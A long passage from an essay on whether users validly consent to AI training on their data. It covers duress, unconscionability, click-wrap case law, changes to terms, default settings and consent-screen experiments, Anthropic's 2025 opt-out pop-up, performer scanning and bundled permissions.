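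The victim can then hold the disqualification against the other party, which cancels the contract, or waive the disqualification and keep the contract. This account explains better than the free-will theory why duress makes contracts voidable rather than void. If the victim had never really chosen anything, as that theory holds, there would be no agreement to keep.

The conduct that disqualifies a party from enforcing a contract depends on the parties' relationship. Experienced companies may press each other hard, but they may not manufacture a crisis and exploit it. A trustee who stands to gain from a deal may lose the right to enforce it after only mild persuasion. Employers may make job-related demands, but they may not use the threat of dismissal to win unrelated concessions. Permanent rights over a worker's face can fairly be called an unrelated concession. Businesses that deal with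 consumers may disqualify themselves by using complex, take-it-or-leave-it terms that would be acceptable between companies.

Kiener and Patterson also expect victims to have used the legal remedies open to them before giving in. They apply this requirement to large companies but hardly at all to consumers, who can't be expected to sue before buying a car. Users with a complaint about AI training would therefore do better under this account than under the ordinary test.

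Like Dougherty's Complaint Principle, the account still needs a way to tell proper from improper pressure, and it offers little help with this. Kiener and Patterson derive the standard for each relationship from its purpose, which for consumer contracts is to let ordinary people take part in markets without being exploited. A chatbot company and its critics could both accept that purpose and still disagree about whether training data is a fair exchange for free answers. Kiener and Patterson acknowledge that their approach is more complicated than a single test, but reply that nothing simpler is possible for this subject. They may be right, but a company with millions of identical agreements needs to know in advance which ones bind.

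### Unfair terms without a threat

Courts can also refuse to enforce terms obtained without a threat. One ground is undue influence, which means abuse of trust or over-persuasion, sometimes by rushing a person into signing. Another is unconscionability. American judges generally look for both procedural unfairness in how the parties reached the agreement, such as a hidden clause or no chance to negotiate, and substantive unfairness in its terms. In many states, a great deal of one can make up for less of the other.

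The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller, who delivered food in Ontario through Uber's app, wanted to bring a class action claiming that drivers were employees. To work for Uber, he had clicked to accept terms that required mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands for every dispute. The fees to start that process were about US$14,500, close to what he earned in a year.

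The majority found that the parties had unequal bargaining power and that this had produced an improvident bargain, one that unduly benefits the stronger side. Heller could not negotiate and could not have been expected to understand the cost of the clause, which did not mention the fees. The judges did not require proof that Uber knew about this weakness or meant to exploit it. They added that a standard form is not unconscionable merely because one side wrote it.

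A user challenging an AI training clause could prove unequal bargaining power as easily as Heller did, but an improvident bargain would be much harder to prove. The clause doesn't cost the user money, the harm to one person is usually small or uncertain, and the company can point to the free service it provides. A voice actor who sold permanent rights to their voice for a small one-time fee would have a better case. American courts apply a stricter test, since the Restatement limits unconscionability to extremely one-sided terms.

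A 1993 directive on unfair contract terms gives consumers in the European Union more protection. A term that the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between them to the consumer's detriment. The rest of the contract normally remains binding. Consumer organisations can challenge terms in court, so the protection doesn't depend on individual users suing.

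Under the directive, courts do not assess the fairness of the price or the main subject of the contract if the company has stated them in plain language. A developer might therefore defend a training clause as the price of its free service. It would have to show that it openly presented the data as the price. But that would mean admitting that access depended on consent to training, which counts against it under the GDPR.

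Copyright law can limit these clauses too. In 2018 a Paris court struck out many of Twitter's terms, including its broad licence to users' posts. Under French law, a contract that transfers an author's rights must specify each right and how the other party may use it. A licence to use posts "in any media, now known or later developed" would probably not meet this requirement, and developers rely on similar phrases to cover AI training.

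### Notice and a click

A user must also have agreed to the terms. In the United States, ticking a box next to "I agree to the terms" nearly always binds users, as long as the page makes clear that the terms are part of the contract. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page, with no click to accept them, usually does not bind users unless they knew about the terms. Most disputes concern designs in between where, according to the small print, users accept the terms by pressing a button with another purpose, such as signing up.

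In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states set two requirements for these cases. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must take some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent. The company in *Berman* lost because its notice was in tiny grey type and its links did not look like links.

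The same court enforced the terms of a mobile game in *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), where a notice under the "Play" button told players that they accepted the terms by tapping it. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court refused to enforce the terms of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. The customer had passed through three sign-up screens that each mentioned the terms, but one notice referred to "signing up" while the button read "Continue", and another did not explain which action would count as agreement. Judge Bybee dissented, warning that small differences in design would now produce opposite results.

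Most of these cases are about arbitration, because companies invoke their terms to keep customers out of court. Judges ask whether the user had notice that terms existed, not whether the user noticed any particular term. A company that passes this test can therefore rely on a training clause deep in the document without showing that any user knew about it.

Website owners face the same rules when they try to keep AI developers out. Many forbid scraping in their terms of service, but *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that these bans are loosely enforced because it is not always clear when website terms bind. A crawler collects pages without ticking a box, so the owner may struggle to show that the company behind it agreed to the terms. A user who licenses years of conversations with one click can therefore be easier to bind than a developer that copies an entire website.

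### Changing the terms for existing users

Companies rarely need to ask for everything at the start, because they reserve the right to change the terms later. The legal scholar Thomas Haley found such a clause in the terms of all 122 leading websites he examined. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI providers can use this power to settle open questions for themselves, including who owns a system's output and who pays if it infringes copyright.

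Posting new terms on a website is not enough by itself to bind customers to them. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted a revised contract online and argued that a customer had accepted it by continuing to make calls. The court disagreed because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes to the contract. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon tried to hold its delivery drivers to new terms that it said it had announced by email. It could not show the email's contents, so the court applied the old terms.

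Under the Restatement, continued use can count as agreement to a new term if the business gives consumers reasonable notice, a chance to review the term, and normally a chance to reject it and stay on the old terms. The original contract may remove the option to stay if people can leave without unreasonable cost or loss. The business must also make the change in good faith and must not undermine a promise that was part of the original bargain. A messaging company that attracted users by promising never to train on their messages could not easily escape that promise, even with prominent notice. Kar and Yu think good faith offers only limited protection, because the standard is vague and courts routinely enforce clauses that allow unilateral changes.

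FTC staff took a stricter view of quiet changes. *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns any company against loosening its data practices and telling people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) concluded that just updating a privacy policy, long the standard practice, may no longer give enough notice.

According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the warning rested partly on a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and shared it. In a 2004 settlement, the FTC barred it from applying such changes to information it already held unless customers opted in. The same rule is right for AI training, because people can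 decide whether to upload photographs after a clear announcement but can no longer make that decision about photographs they uploaded over the previous ten years.

The warning is staff guidance that does not bind courts, and its weight under the FTC's later leadership is uncertain. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency has removed at least three other AI posts from the same period.

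Some policy changes cannot produce agreement, however clearly a company announces them. Tan (2024), in *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*, describes how Google changed eight words of its privacy policy in July 2023 to state that it could use public information to train its chatbot and other services. Google may have been right to disclose this, but public information includes the writing of people who have never opened a Google account, and Google cannot obtain their consent through a policy that doesn't reach them.

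### Boilerplate as "pseudo-contract"

Kar and Yu go further and argue that much of the text behind the "agree" button is not part of the contract. Courts interpreting a contract are supposed to look for the common meaning of the parties. People create common meaning by cooperating in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that this cooperation includes saying no more than the purpose requires and saying it clearly. Kar and Yu call text that breaks these norms "pseudo-contract".

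Kar and Yu propose a test that Kar developed earlier with Margaret Jane Radin. The judge first decides whether the parties made a contract, then imagines the transaction as a face-to-face conversation and asks whether the disputed text could plausibly have been part of it. They apply the test to *The New York Times* website, where a reader who wants to see an article accepts nearly 8,700 words of terms and acknowledges a privacy policy of almost 11,000. Nobody would sit through that conversation to read one article, so under the test the reader has agreed to provide an email address and log in, but not to let the newspaper build a profile of their interests with machine learning or disclose it to other companies.

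The newspaper could still get permission for those things by asking openly. Kar and Yu sketch a page with three buttons, for full privacy, for personalised services, and for personalised services with data selling, possibly at different prices. A chatbot company could ask permission for training in one sentence. It could also keep updating its contact details and help pages without asking, because nobody needs to agree to that sort of text.

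Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass (2019) replied to the earlier version of the theory in *One-Legged Contracting*, arguing that it is arbitrary to make shared meaning the core of contract. They add that the test doesn't ensure that companies communicate the terms that pass it, and that it would restrict freedom of contract and probably leave consumers worse off. Solum (2019), in *Contractual Communication*, builds on the theory's use of Grice but questions its distinction between contract and pseudo-contract.

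Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, are sympathetic but doubt that readers would behave as Kar and Yu hope. Even a few paragraphs may be more than most people want to read. Consumers might use AI agents to decline terms they dislike, but companies might then promote agents that accept too much, or offer small discounts in exchange for broad permission. These problems are a good reason to expect modest results, but they don't justify enforcing the 11,000 words.

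The proposal is also limited because removing a training clause from the contract does not forbid training, but only leaves the matter to the background law. In Europe the company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, but in much of the United States it might train on the same messages anyway. It could no longer use the clause to claim that users had agreed, though.

Courts enforce such text every day, so pseudo-contract is plainly wrong as an account of what courts do, as Kar and Yu acknowledge. It explains what people have agreed to much better, and it also fits Millum and Bromwich's standard for valid consent.

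### Enforceable but invalid, valid but unenforceable

A court may enforce a licence that rests on morally invalid consent. Suppose a photo service that promised to store a family's pictures indefinitely threatens to delete them unless the family permits AI training. The family agrees and keeps using the service for two years. A court might hold them to the licence because they could have sued instead of agreeing, or because they waited too long to object. But the company still got their agreement by threatening to break a promise, and the delay doesn't make that consent morally valid unless they have since decided, free of the threat, that they don't mind.

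Courts have good reasons for these rules. People could not rely on signatures if signers could undo them years later by describing their state of mind, and no judge could examine the thoughts of 50 million users. These reasons support enforcing the licence, but they do not show that the users gave valid consent. A developer that wins such a case may hold users to the terms, but it still needs another argument that training did not wrong them.

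Consent can also be valid without an enforceable licence. A user might read terms in small grey print and be glad to contribute, but a court might later find the print too inconspicuous to form a contract. Even so, the developer does the user no wrong by training on their data. Likewise, a blogger who emails a developer "use my posts however you like" has usually made no binding promise, because common law courts generally require each side to give something in exchange. The developer may still act on the email until the blogger changes their mind.

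People can normally withdraw their consent, but a contract can take away that option. Many terms of service describe their licence as "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and a court may enforce those words against someone who agreed freely and now regrets it. Few people would object if the agreement concerned a photograph sold to a magazine, because sellers expect to give up control of what they sell. Such terms are harder to accept when they cover a person's voice or private conversations. If people cannot validly promise never to withdraw permission to use that kind of data, then training a new model on it after a person objects wrongs that person, even though the licence is enforceable and the original consent was valid.

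## Deadlines and default settings

Terms of service can bind people who never read them, and many people skip the terms because they are busy. Companies often set a deadline for responding to new training terms, or show the terms on a screen that blocks what the user was doing. Nobody threatens these users, and some would lose nothing by declining. If hurrying them makes their consent doubtful, duress cannot fully explain why.

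### What is wrong with haste

The Belmont Report lists "too little time for consideration" under comprehension, along with disorganised explanations and too few chances to ask questions. On that view, a researcher can fix a rushed consent process by explaining the study more slowly and testing whether people have understood.

Fleming (1966), writing for a California appeals court in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, identified a different problem with haste. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district's superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. By his account, they told him to resign immediately, because there was no time to consult a lawyer and the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He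 signed. The charges were dismissed in July, but the district refused to take him back.

The court rejected most of Odorizzi's arguments. He could not plead duress, because the officials were entitled and even obliged to begin dismissal proceedings, or mistake, because both sides knew the material facts. But the court let him pursue a claim of undue influence in the contract-law sense, which Fleming describes as pressure that overcomes the will without convincing the judgement. Fleming lists seven signs of it, and four concern time: raising the matter at an unusual hour, demanding that the person finish it at once, stressing what delay will cost, and saying there is no time to consult anyone. The others are an unusual place, several persuaders against one person, and the absence of advisers. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it did not establish that the visit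 went as Odorizzi described.

Fleming thought Odorizzi would almost certainly have had no complaint if the superintendent had called him to the office during business hours, explained the choice, told him he was free to consult a lawyer, and given him the night to decide. He would still have faced the same dismissal proceedings.

The two accounts differ when a person understands the terms but has to decide in a rush. Suppose an AI company phones a freelance translator at a quarter to five on a Friday. It offers a place on a well-paid project if the translator agrees by five o'clock to let it train on ten years of their work. The translator knows exactly what training is, but has no time to ask colleagues what they were paid, check whether old clients own some of the translations, or work out whether they can manage without the project. If haste matters only because it causes misunderstanding,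 there is nothing wrong with this call.

In discussing voluntariness, the commission also condemned people in authority who urge a course of action on someone. The Common Rule requires that people have enough opportunity to consider whether to take part. A review board could therefore object to the phone call, but it would have to consider more than comprehension.

Haste does not always invalidate consent, however. A patient with a ruptured appendix has to decide within the hour, and the surgeon may rely on the answer. Fleming also denies that buying a dress on impulse entitles a shopper to return it. A better test is whether the person receiving consent had a good reason for the hurry. In *Moore v. Moore*, an older case that Fleming discusses, relatives persuaded a pregnant widow to sign away her share of her husband's estate within two days of his funeral. The judges observed that the business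 could have waited for weeks without harming anyone. Because the relatives offered no explanation, the judges inferred that they had chosen the moment because she was more likely to agree then.

An AI developer will rarely have as good a reason for a deadline as the surgeon. Ten years of translations will be as useful next month as they are today. A developer that has already scheduled a training run can include the people who have answered and leave the rest for a later model.

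It is less clear that the translator's consent is morally invalid. Dougherty's Complaint Principle concerns penalties for refusing, whereas a deadline penalises people for taking time to think. We could extend the principle to deadlines by asking whether the person has a legitimate complaint about that penalty. The translator's complaint is fairly weak, since the company could have withdrawn its offer altogether. Dougherty's scalar approach lets us say that needless haste weakens the translator's consent without making it worthless.

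### Deadlines, defaults and interruptions

The simplest way online services put users under time pressure is to set a short deadline after which an offer lapses or an account closes. People who miss it may lose something valuable, but the company draws no false conclusion about them and does not take their failure to reply as permission to train on their data.

A deadline is more dangerous for consent when a default takes effect after it. Suppose a photo service emails its users that it will start training on their albums in 30 days unless they object. Some users will read the email and decide they don't mind. Others will be ill or travelling, or the message will go to an address they no longer check. After 30 days, the company cannot tell these groups apart, and the default applies to all of them. A longer deadline would reduce the number who miss it, but even a year's notice would not help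 someone who never opens the email.

A prompt that interrupts a task can put pressure on users even without a deadline, because they want to get back to work and the quickest way is usually to press the largest button. WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020) reports that European regulators accept that a request may have to interrupt people to be effective, although under recital 32 of the GDPR, companies should not disrupt a service unnecessarily. The regulators also recognise that constant requests produce what Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020) calls "click fatigue", in which people stop reading the questions. A company can reduce the pressure by asking when people open the app, before they have typed anything, and by making "no" as quick to press as "yes".

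### Why silence is not consent

The leading European decision on defaults arose from an online lottery. In September 2013 the German company Planet49 asked entrants for their names and addresses and showed them two checkboxes. The first was empty, and people had to tick it to enter, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. The second was already ticked and allowed the company to place cookies, small files that would record users' behaviour on advertisers' websites. An appeals court in Frankfurt accepted the second box because users would realise they could untick it.

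In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies. The judges reasoned that the law requires an "indication" of a person's wishes, so the person has to do something. If a user leaves a tick in place, nobody can tell whether they agreed, because they may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed it. The company, Planet49, argued that users had at least pressed the button to enter its lottery. But consent has to be specific, and asking to enter a lottery is not asking for cookies.

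The Planet49 case began under older legislation, but the judges held that the answer was the same under the GDPR, whose recital 32 rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent. They did not decide whether the company could require people to accept advertising to enter its lottery, because the German court had not asked.

The Planet49 ruling applies only to companies that rely on consent. A developer that relies on legitimate interests, as Meta did for Europeans' public posts, does not need to treat silence as agreement, but it also cannot claim that silence is consent.

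Silence can sometimes express real agreement. A committee chair who asks "any objections?" may treat a quiet room as approval, because everyone heard the question, knows what silence will mean and can object with one word. A company that emails millions of people cannot assume any of this. Some people who don't reply may be happy for the company to use their data, and using it would not wrong them, but the company doesn't know who they are. If it waits for an answer, it loses some data that people would gladly have given, but it wrongs no one. Treating silence as agreement can wrong people, because the company would then train on the data of some who would have refused.

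### Experiments on consent screens

Experiments show how much a screen's design affects people's answers. In a study published in 2002, Eric Johnson and two colleagues asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About 48 percent agreed when they had to tick a box to be included, while about 96 percent stayed in when they had to tick a box to be left out. About half of the agreement in the second group therefore came from the default.

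Christine Utz and colleagues later ran three experiments with cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, varying the notice's position, choices and wording. They estimated that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively allow third-party cookies if the notice followed the GDPR's principles by asking separately about each purpose and preselecting nothing. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people the eight most common notice designs. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect was large and consistent with the other results.

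People who follow a default may still care about the choice, in which case the default can harm them. In 2020, Dominique Machuletz and Rainer Böhme ran an experiment with 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once accepted more purposes than the control group and were worse at remembering what they had chosen. When reminded, they regretted the choice more often, which suggests that they were not all indifferent.

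Interruptions have a similar effect. In an experiment that Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published in 2010, about 80,000 users of a privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. More than half answered in under eight seconds, too quickly to have read the text. Users were also more likely to agree the more the request looked like a software licence, apparently because they had become used to clicking through such licences over the years. A longer deadline does not help people who will spend only a few seconds on the decision whenever they make it.

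These experiments concern surveys, cookies and software, and people may take more care over their private conversations with a chatbot. Still, when a screen presets either acceptance or refusal, the acceptance rate is poor evidence of whether users want to contribute or object.

### Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, changed its consumer terms on 28 August 2025. Until then, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), it had trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would ask all Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Business, government, education and developer accounts were not affected.

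New users chose whether to allow training during sign-up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small training switch that was already on. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

The switch also controlled how long Anthropic kept conversations. It would store them for five years if the user allowed training, and for the existing 30 days if not. Users who overlooked the switch agreed to both training and storage about sixty times longer. Both changes applied only to new or resumed conversations. Users could change the setting at any time, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations for future training. Wheeler notes that with the switch off, the company could still process conversations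 it had flagged for safety review or that users had sent as feedback.

Existing users originally had until 28 September to decide, according to a mid-September client note from the law firm Goldfarb, *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic then moved the deadline to 8 October, which gave users 41 days instead of 31. Its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the move as one of "two minor updates".

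Accounts differ on what happened to people who did nothing. According to The Decoder, anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing Anthropic to train on their chats. But according to Anthropic's announcement, after 8 October users had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude. By that account, people who ignored the pop-up lost access until they answered, and Anthropic did not treat their silence as consent. The default setting took effect when someone pressed "Accept" without touching the switch, which allowed training whether they did so in August or in October.

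This helps explain why the two sides describe the same screen differently. Anthropic wrote of giving users "the choice to allow" training and of using chats "if you choose to allow us to", which is how one would describe an opt-in. Wheeler calls the change a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Goldfarb wrote that Anthropic could now train on the data "by default". Anthropic is right that nobody's data went into training without a click. But the screen was an opt-out in the sense that matters for consent, as the critics say, because users had to act on the training question to refuse but not to agree. An opt-in would have needed a switch that started in the off position, or two equal buttons with neither preselected. Anthropic could easily have used two buttons, since it already required every user to make a selection.

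The time pressure in this case was mild, since 41 days is much longer than the evening Odorizzi had. Users who declined kept the same service and 30-day storage. They were never under duress. The deadline mattered mainly because people who put off the decision eventually saw the screen when they wanted to use Claude for something else, and were then likely to press the big button.

The consent was therefore valid for users who noticed the switch and left it on, but not for those who pressed "Accept" to get rid of the window without realising that it mentioned training. Anthropic could not tell from its records of the switch alone which users had validly consented.

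The Decoder concluded that the design clearly violated the GDPR. Planet49 supports this conclusion if Anthropic relied on consent as its legal basis in Europe, because a preset switch works like a pre-ticked box. If Anthropic relied on legitimate interests instead, the switch was a way to object, and a regulator would apply the balancing test.

Other chatbot companies also train on conversations unless users stop them. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI alongside Claude as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses and let users opt out. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had training switched on for ChatGPT users from the start. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes collection by default as common among AI tools.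 Olivato (2024), in *Opt-out or consent?*, had already found that large technology companies tended to use their terms of service in this way.

Anthropic's pop-up gave people a better chance to refuse than a setting they must find in a menu, because it put the question in front of them, but it protected them less than Anthropic's earlier policy. It also drew more criticism than OpenAI's arrangement, perhaps because users notice a change more than a setting that was there when they joined. Regulators should scrutinize original settings as closely as changes, or companies will learn to switch training on at launch and never ask.

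In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) doubts that settings give people a real choice. Someone who turns off location tracking in one app still reveals their location through another, and someone who gives up their phone loses touch with other people. This is a serious objection to privacy settings, but it applies less to a training switch, which stops one company from training on one set of conversations if the company honours it. Still, a person who uses six chatbots has to find six settings and check them again whenever the terms change.

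### Scanning performers on set

Film and television producers scan performers to make digital replicas of them. Bertie Carvel, an actor in *The Crown*, says in *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns* that performers are taken into a studio, or sometimes a mobile pod. Scans differ from chatbot conversations because a producer can ask for one after the performer has taken the job and make it during a working day, with a crew waiting.

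A performer who first hears about the scan on the day it happens faces several of Fleming's signs of undue influence at once. The place is unfamiliar, the production wants an immediate answer, and the performer's agent is probably somewhere else. The performer may understand what a scan is and what producers can do with it well enough to pass a comprehension test, but still agree to avoid holding up the shoot or seeming difficult to employ. Fleming also looks for weakness in the person under pressure, such as exhaustion or distress, though extreme pressure can make up for its absence. An ordinary request on a busy set might not meet the legal test, but it would still be a poor way to get permission for something so personal.

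In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they were prepared to refuse scans to secure protections against AI. Screen Daily reports that 7,746 members were eligible to vote, all of whom had worked under the union's agreements with Pact, the producers' trade body, since 2021. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), turnout was 75.1 percent and 99.6 percent of voters said yes, or about 5,800 people.

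The question was about refusing scans as a bargaining tactic, so the result does not show that 5,800 performers object to scanning as such. IBC explains that the ballot was only indicative and that members would need a separate statutory ballot before they could lawfully take industrial action. Until then, a performer who refused a scan would have had no legal protection for doing so. That is a reason to be careful about treating agreement on set as willingness. Many people who would have refused alongside their colleagues may well have agreed when a producer asked them alone.

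Negotiations with Pact produced an offer in November 2026. If members approved it in the ballot that closed on 30 November, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. EconoTimes cites a report in *The Guardian* that producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas and get permission for each project. This would prevent a producer from treating one hurried yes as lasting consent. But according to the same report, the offer contains no explicit protection against training AI systems on performances, although the union had asked for informed consent to this. A performer could therefore control the use of their replica and still have no say over whether a company trains a model on their performances.

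The offer does address haste in auditions. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that performers would get at least 72 hours' notice to prepare audition videos they record at home. The same period would suit scans. A producer who sends the request three days ahead, with the intended uses in writing, gives the performer time to call an agent and say no before the crew is waiting at the scanning pod.

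## Permissions joined in one agreement

Three days' notice helps a performer less if the request covers several things and the performer must accept or refuse them all together. Many requests for AI training data seek this kind of bundled grant, a single agreement that joins permission to train AI with other permissions or with access to a service. Bundling can pressure people to agree, which affects P3, the premise that their consent is valid. It also casts doubt on P4, the premise that the consent covers this use, because it may be unclear what someone who accepted a package agreed to.

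### Three ways to bundle

A company can make access to its product conditional on permission to train. A transcription app might state on its sign-up page that it trains on every recording, and that people who object should use something else. Anyone who reads this and signs up knows they are permitting training, so P4 is true. Only P3 is in doubt, and it depends on whether the company may set this condition.

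A company can also combine training with other uses of data in one permission. Suppose the app has a single switch for "personalisation, research and AI training". A user who wants the app to learn their vocabulary must also permit the other two uses. If they read the label, their consent covers all three, but the company cannot tell which they wanted, and the user cannot later withdraw consent for one use and keep the others. Anthropic's 2025 switch combined training with five years of storage, so users could not allow training and still have their conversations deleted after 30 days.

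A company can also hide training in a broad phrase such as "to improve our products". This puts P4 in real doubt, because consent covers only what the person could reasonably take the words to mean, a standard close to the one for broad consent in American research. Someone who accepts the phrase may not have agreed to training, even though a language model is a product and training improves it, just as a homeowner who asks a decorator to "improve the kitchen" has not agreed to have a wall removed.

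The uses a phrase covers can also change over time. Someone who accepted "improve our services" in 2015 would have thought of faster search or fewer crashes. Someone who accepts the same words in 2026 may well suspect AI training, so the phrase might cover training for the 2026 user but not for the 2015 user. A company that wants permission from both can avoid the problem by writing "train AI models" and asking the 2015 user again.

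### Does accepting a package mean accepting every part?

A company can argue that people who accept a package accept everything in it. A tenant who weighs a ban on pets against the flat's advantages and signs the lease cannot later justify keeping a dog by saying they only wanted the flat. On this view, a user who knowingly accepts a service whose terms include training AI on their data has permitted the training, even if they dislike it.

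The objection is that acceptance shows only that the person preferred the whole package to nothing. Let *s* be what the service is worth to a user, and *c* what it would take to make up for their dislike of training. The user accepts if *s* is greater than *c*, so acceptance does not show that *c* is small. A freelancer who finds every client through one platform, for example, may accept while disliking the training intensely, because *s* is so large.

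Both sides are right, because the argument is about permission and the objection is about willingness. Someone who agrees to two things together permits both, but may not want both. Consent can be valid even when people dislike what they permit, as when patients agree to surgery. The objection therefore shows that a company should not report that 95 percent of its users "chose to contribute" when they could not have the service otherwise, but it does not show that bundled consent is invalid.

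A user who dislikes training permits it under pressure, because refusing would mean losing *s*. Under Dougherty's Complaint Principle, this pressure matters if the user has a legitimate complaint about the company making the service depend on permission. To judge the complaint, we need to know how much the user loses by refusing and whether the company had any reason for this condition other than getting permission.

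### A test for separability

When an agreement joins several permissions, it helps to ask whether the company could provide the service without the training permission, and what the person would lose by refusing that permission alone.

Suppose a translation app has 100 users, each of whom values it at $10 a month. Each user costs the company $4 a month and brings in $5 from advertising. Permission to train on a user's texts is worth another $1 to the company. Sixty users don't mind training. Thirty would need $3 a month as compensation, and ten would need $12.

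If the company makes training a condition of using the app, the first 60 accept, the next 30 accept reluctantly, and the last ten leave. The company can then report that 90 percent of its users agreed. If it asks about training separately, all 100 stay and 60 agree. A third of the 90 agreements were therefore given only because training was a condition of using the app.

The company could provide the app without the permission, since advertising already covers its costs. If the company let users refuse training alone, they would lose nothing by refusing. Under the bundle, a user who withholds the permission, which is worth $1 to the company, loses an app worth $10 a month. The company still has a motive to bundle, because it earns $180 a month that way and only $160 if it asks separately. Its users lose more than it gains, because the 30 reluctant users together bear a $90 loss from unwanted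 training and the ten who leave give up $100 worth of service.

Nobody has such exact figures, and few people could put a price on their private messages. But there is often good evidence about whether a company needs permission to train on users' data in order to provide its service. If it already serves business customers without training on their data, it evidently does not. The company can also list what a user would lose by refusing, and explain why each loss follows from not having the data.

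Sometimes a service can't be provided without training. A person who is losing their speech to illness may record their voice so that an app can build a synthetic copy. They have asked for training on those recordings, but this doesn't permit the company to use them in its other models. Spam filters are a harder case. A filter that learns from messages its users mark as junk would work just as well if one user refused, but badly if everyone did. The company can fairly argue that it needs most people to take part, but to show that it must compel them, it would need to know how many would refuse. The surest way to find out is to ask for permission to train separately from the rest of the agreement.

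Consent can still be valid when a bundle fails the test. A bakery that sells rolls only by the dozen could easily sell one, but its customers' purchases are valid. But if the company could have asked for each permission separately and users would lose a lot by refusing, their acceptance is poor evidence that they are willing. When the company has also broken a promise or shut out its rivals, its users have a complaint about the bundle itself.

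### Separate consent for separate purposes

The GDPR's rule on conditionality makes part of this test a legal requirement. Another rule, which regulators call granularity, covers how organisations ask for consent. If an organisation has several purposes, recital 32 requires consent for all of them. Recital 43 presumes that consent is not free if people cannot consent separately to different kinds of processing where that would be appropriate. Under Article 7(2), a request for consent in a document that also deals with other matters must be clearly distinguishable from them.

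The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of a retailer that asks customers, in a single request, whether it may send them marketing emails and share their details with other companies in its group. These are two purposes, so the consent is not valid. The retailer can't rely on it even for the emails, which many customers might have agreed to. A developer that uses one switch for both training and personalisation takes the same risk.

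Organisations need not ask about every technical step. One question can cover copying, cleaning and training on a set of messages, because these steps all serve one purpose. It is less clear whether "AI training" is a single purpose. Some users would accept training for a model that suggests replies within an email app but refuse it for a general-purpose model that the company sells to others.

Data from different sources can also require separate consent. In *Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that Facebook's users should be able to consent separately to Meta's use of data about their activity outside Facebook. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company should ask users separately about what they type to the chatbot and about the email account they connect to it.

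Broad phrases often fail to meet these rules. In 2013 the working party of national regulators that preceded the EDPB gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. A separate, specific question largely settles P4, because a person who ticks "train AI models on my messages" has agreed to that specific use. But developers that rely on legitimate interests don't have to ask the question.

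### The case for bundling

Companies can argue that bundles fund free services and keep prices down. Suppose the translation app earned only $3.20 per user from advertising. It would then make 20 cents on each user who allowed training and lose 80 cents on each who refused. If it asked separately, it would lose $20 a month, while with the bundle it would make a profit of $18. Without the bundle, the free app might close, and the 60 users who never minded training would lose it too.

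The company could instead charge 80 cents a month to people who refuse training. The 30 reluctant users would be better off paying, and so would the ten who had left. The company would make $12. This does not always work, because collecting such small payments may cost more than they bring in, and some people cannot pay. In Europe the fee would also raise the questions about "consent or pay". Bundling is therefore sometimes a reasonable way to fund a small service. The company should then tell people plainly that they must allow training in exchange for the service, and be able to show that it needs the money.

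The other defence of bundling is that it spares people from prompts. This is a good reason to combine uses that nearly everyone expects, such as fixing crashes and blocking fraud, because it limits click fatigue. It doesn't justify including training, which many users would refuse. A company that asks few routine questions can ask a separate one about training, and users are more likely to notice it.

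### Meta's commercial terms

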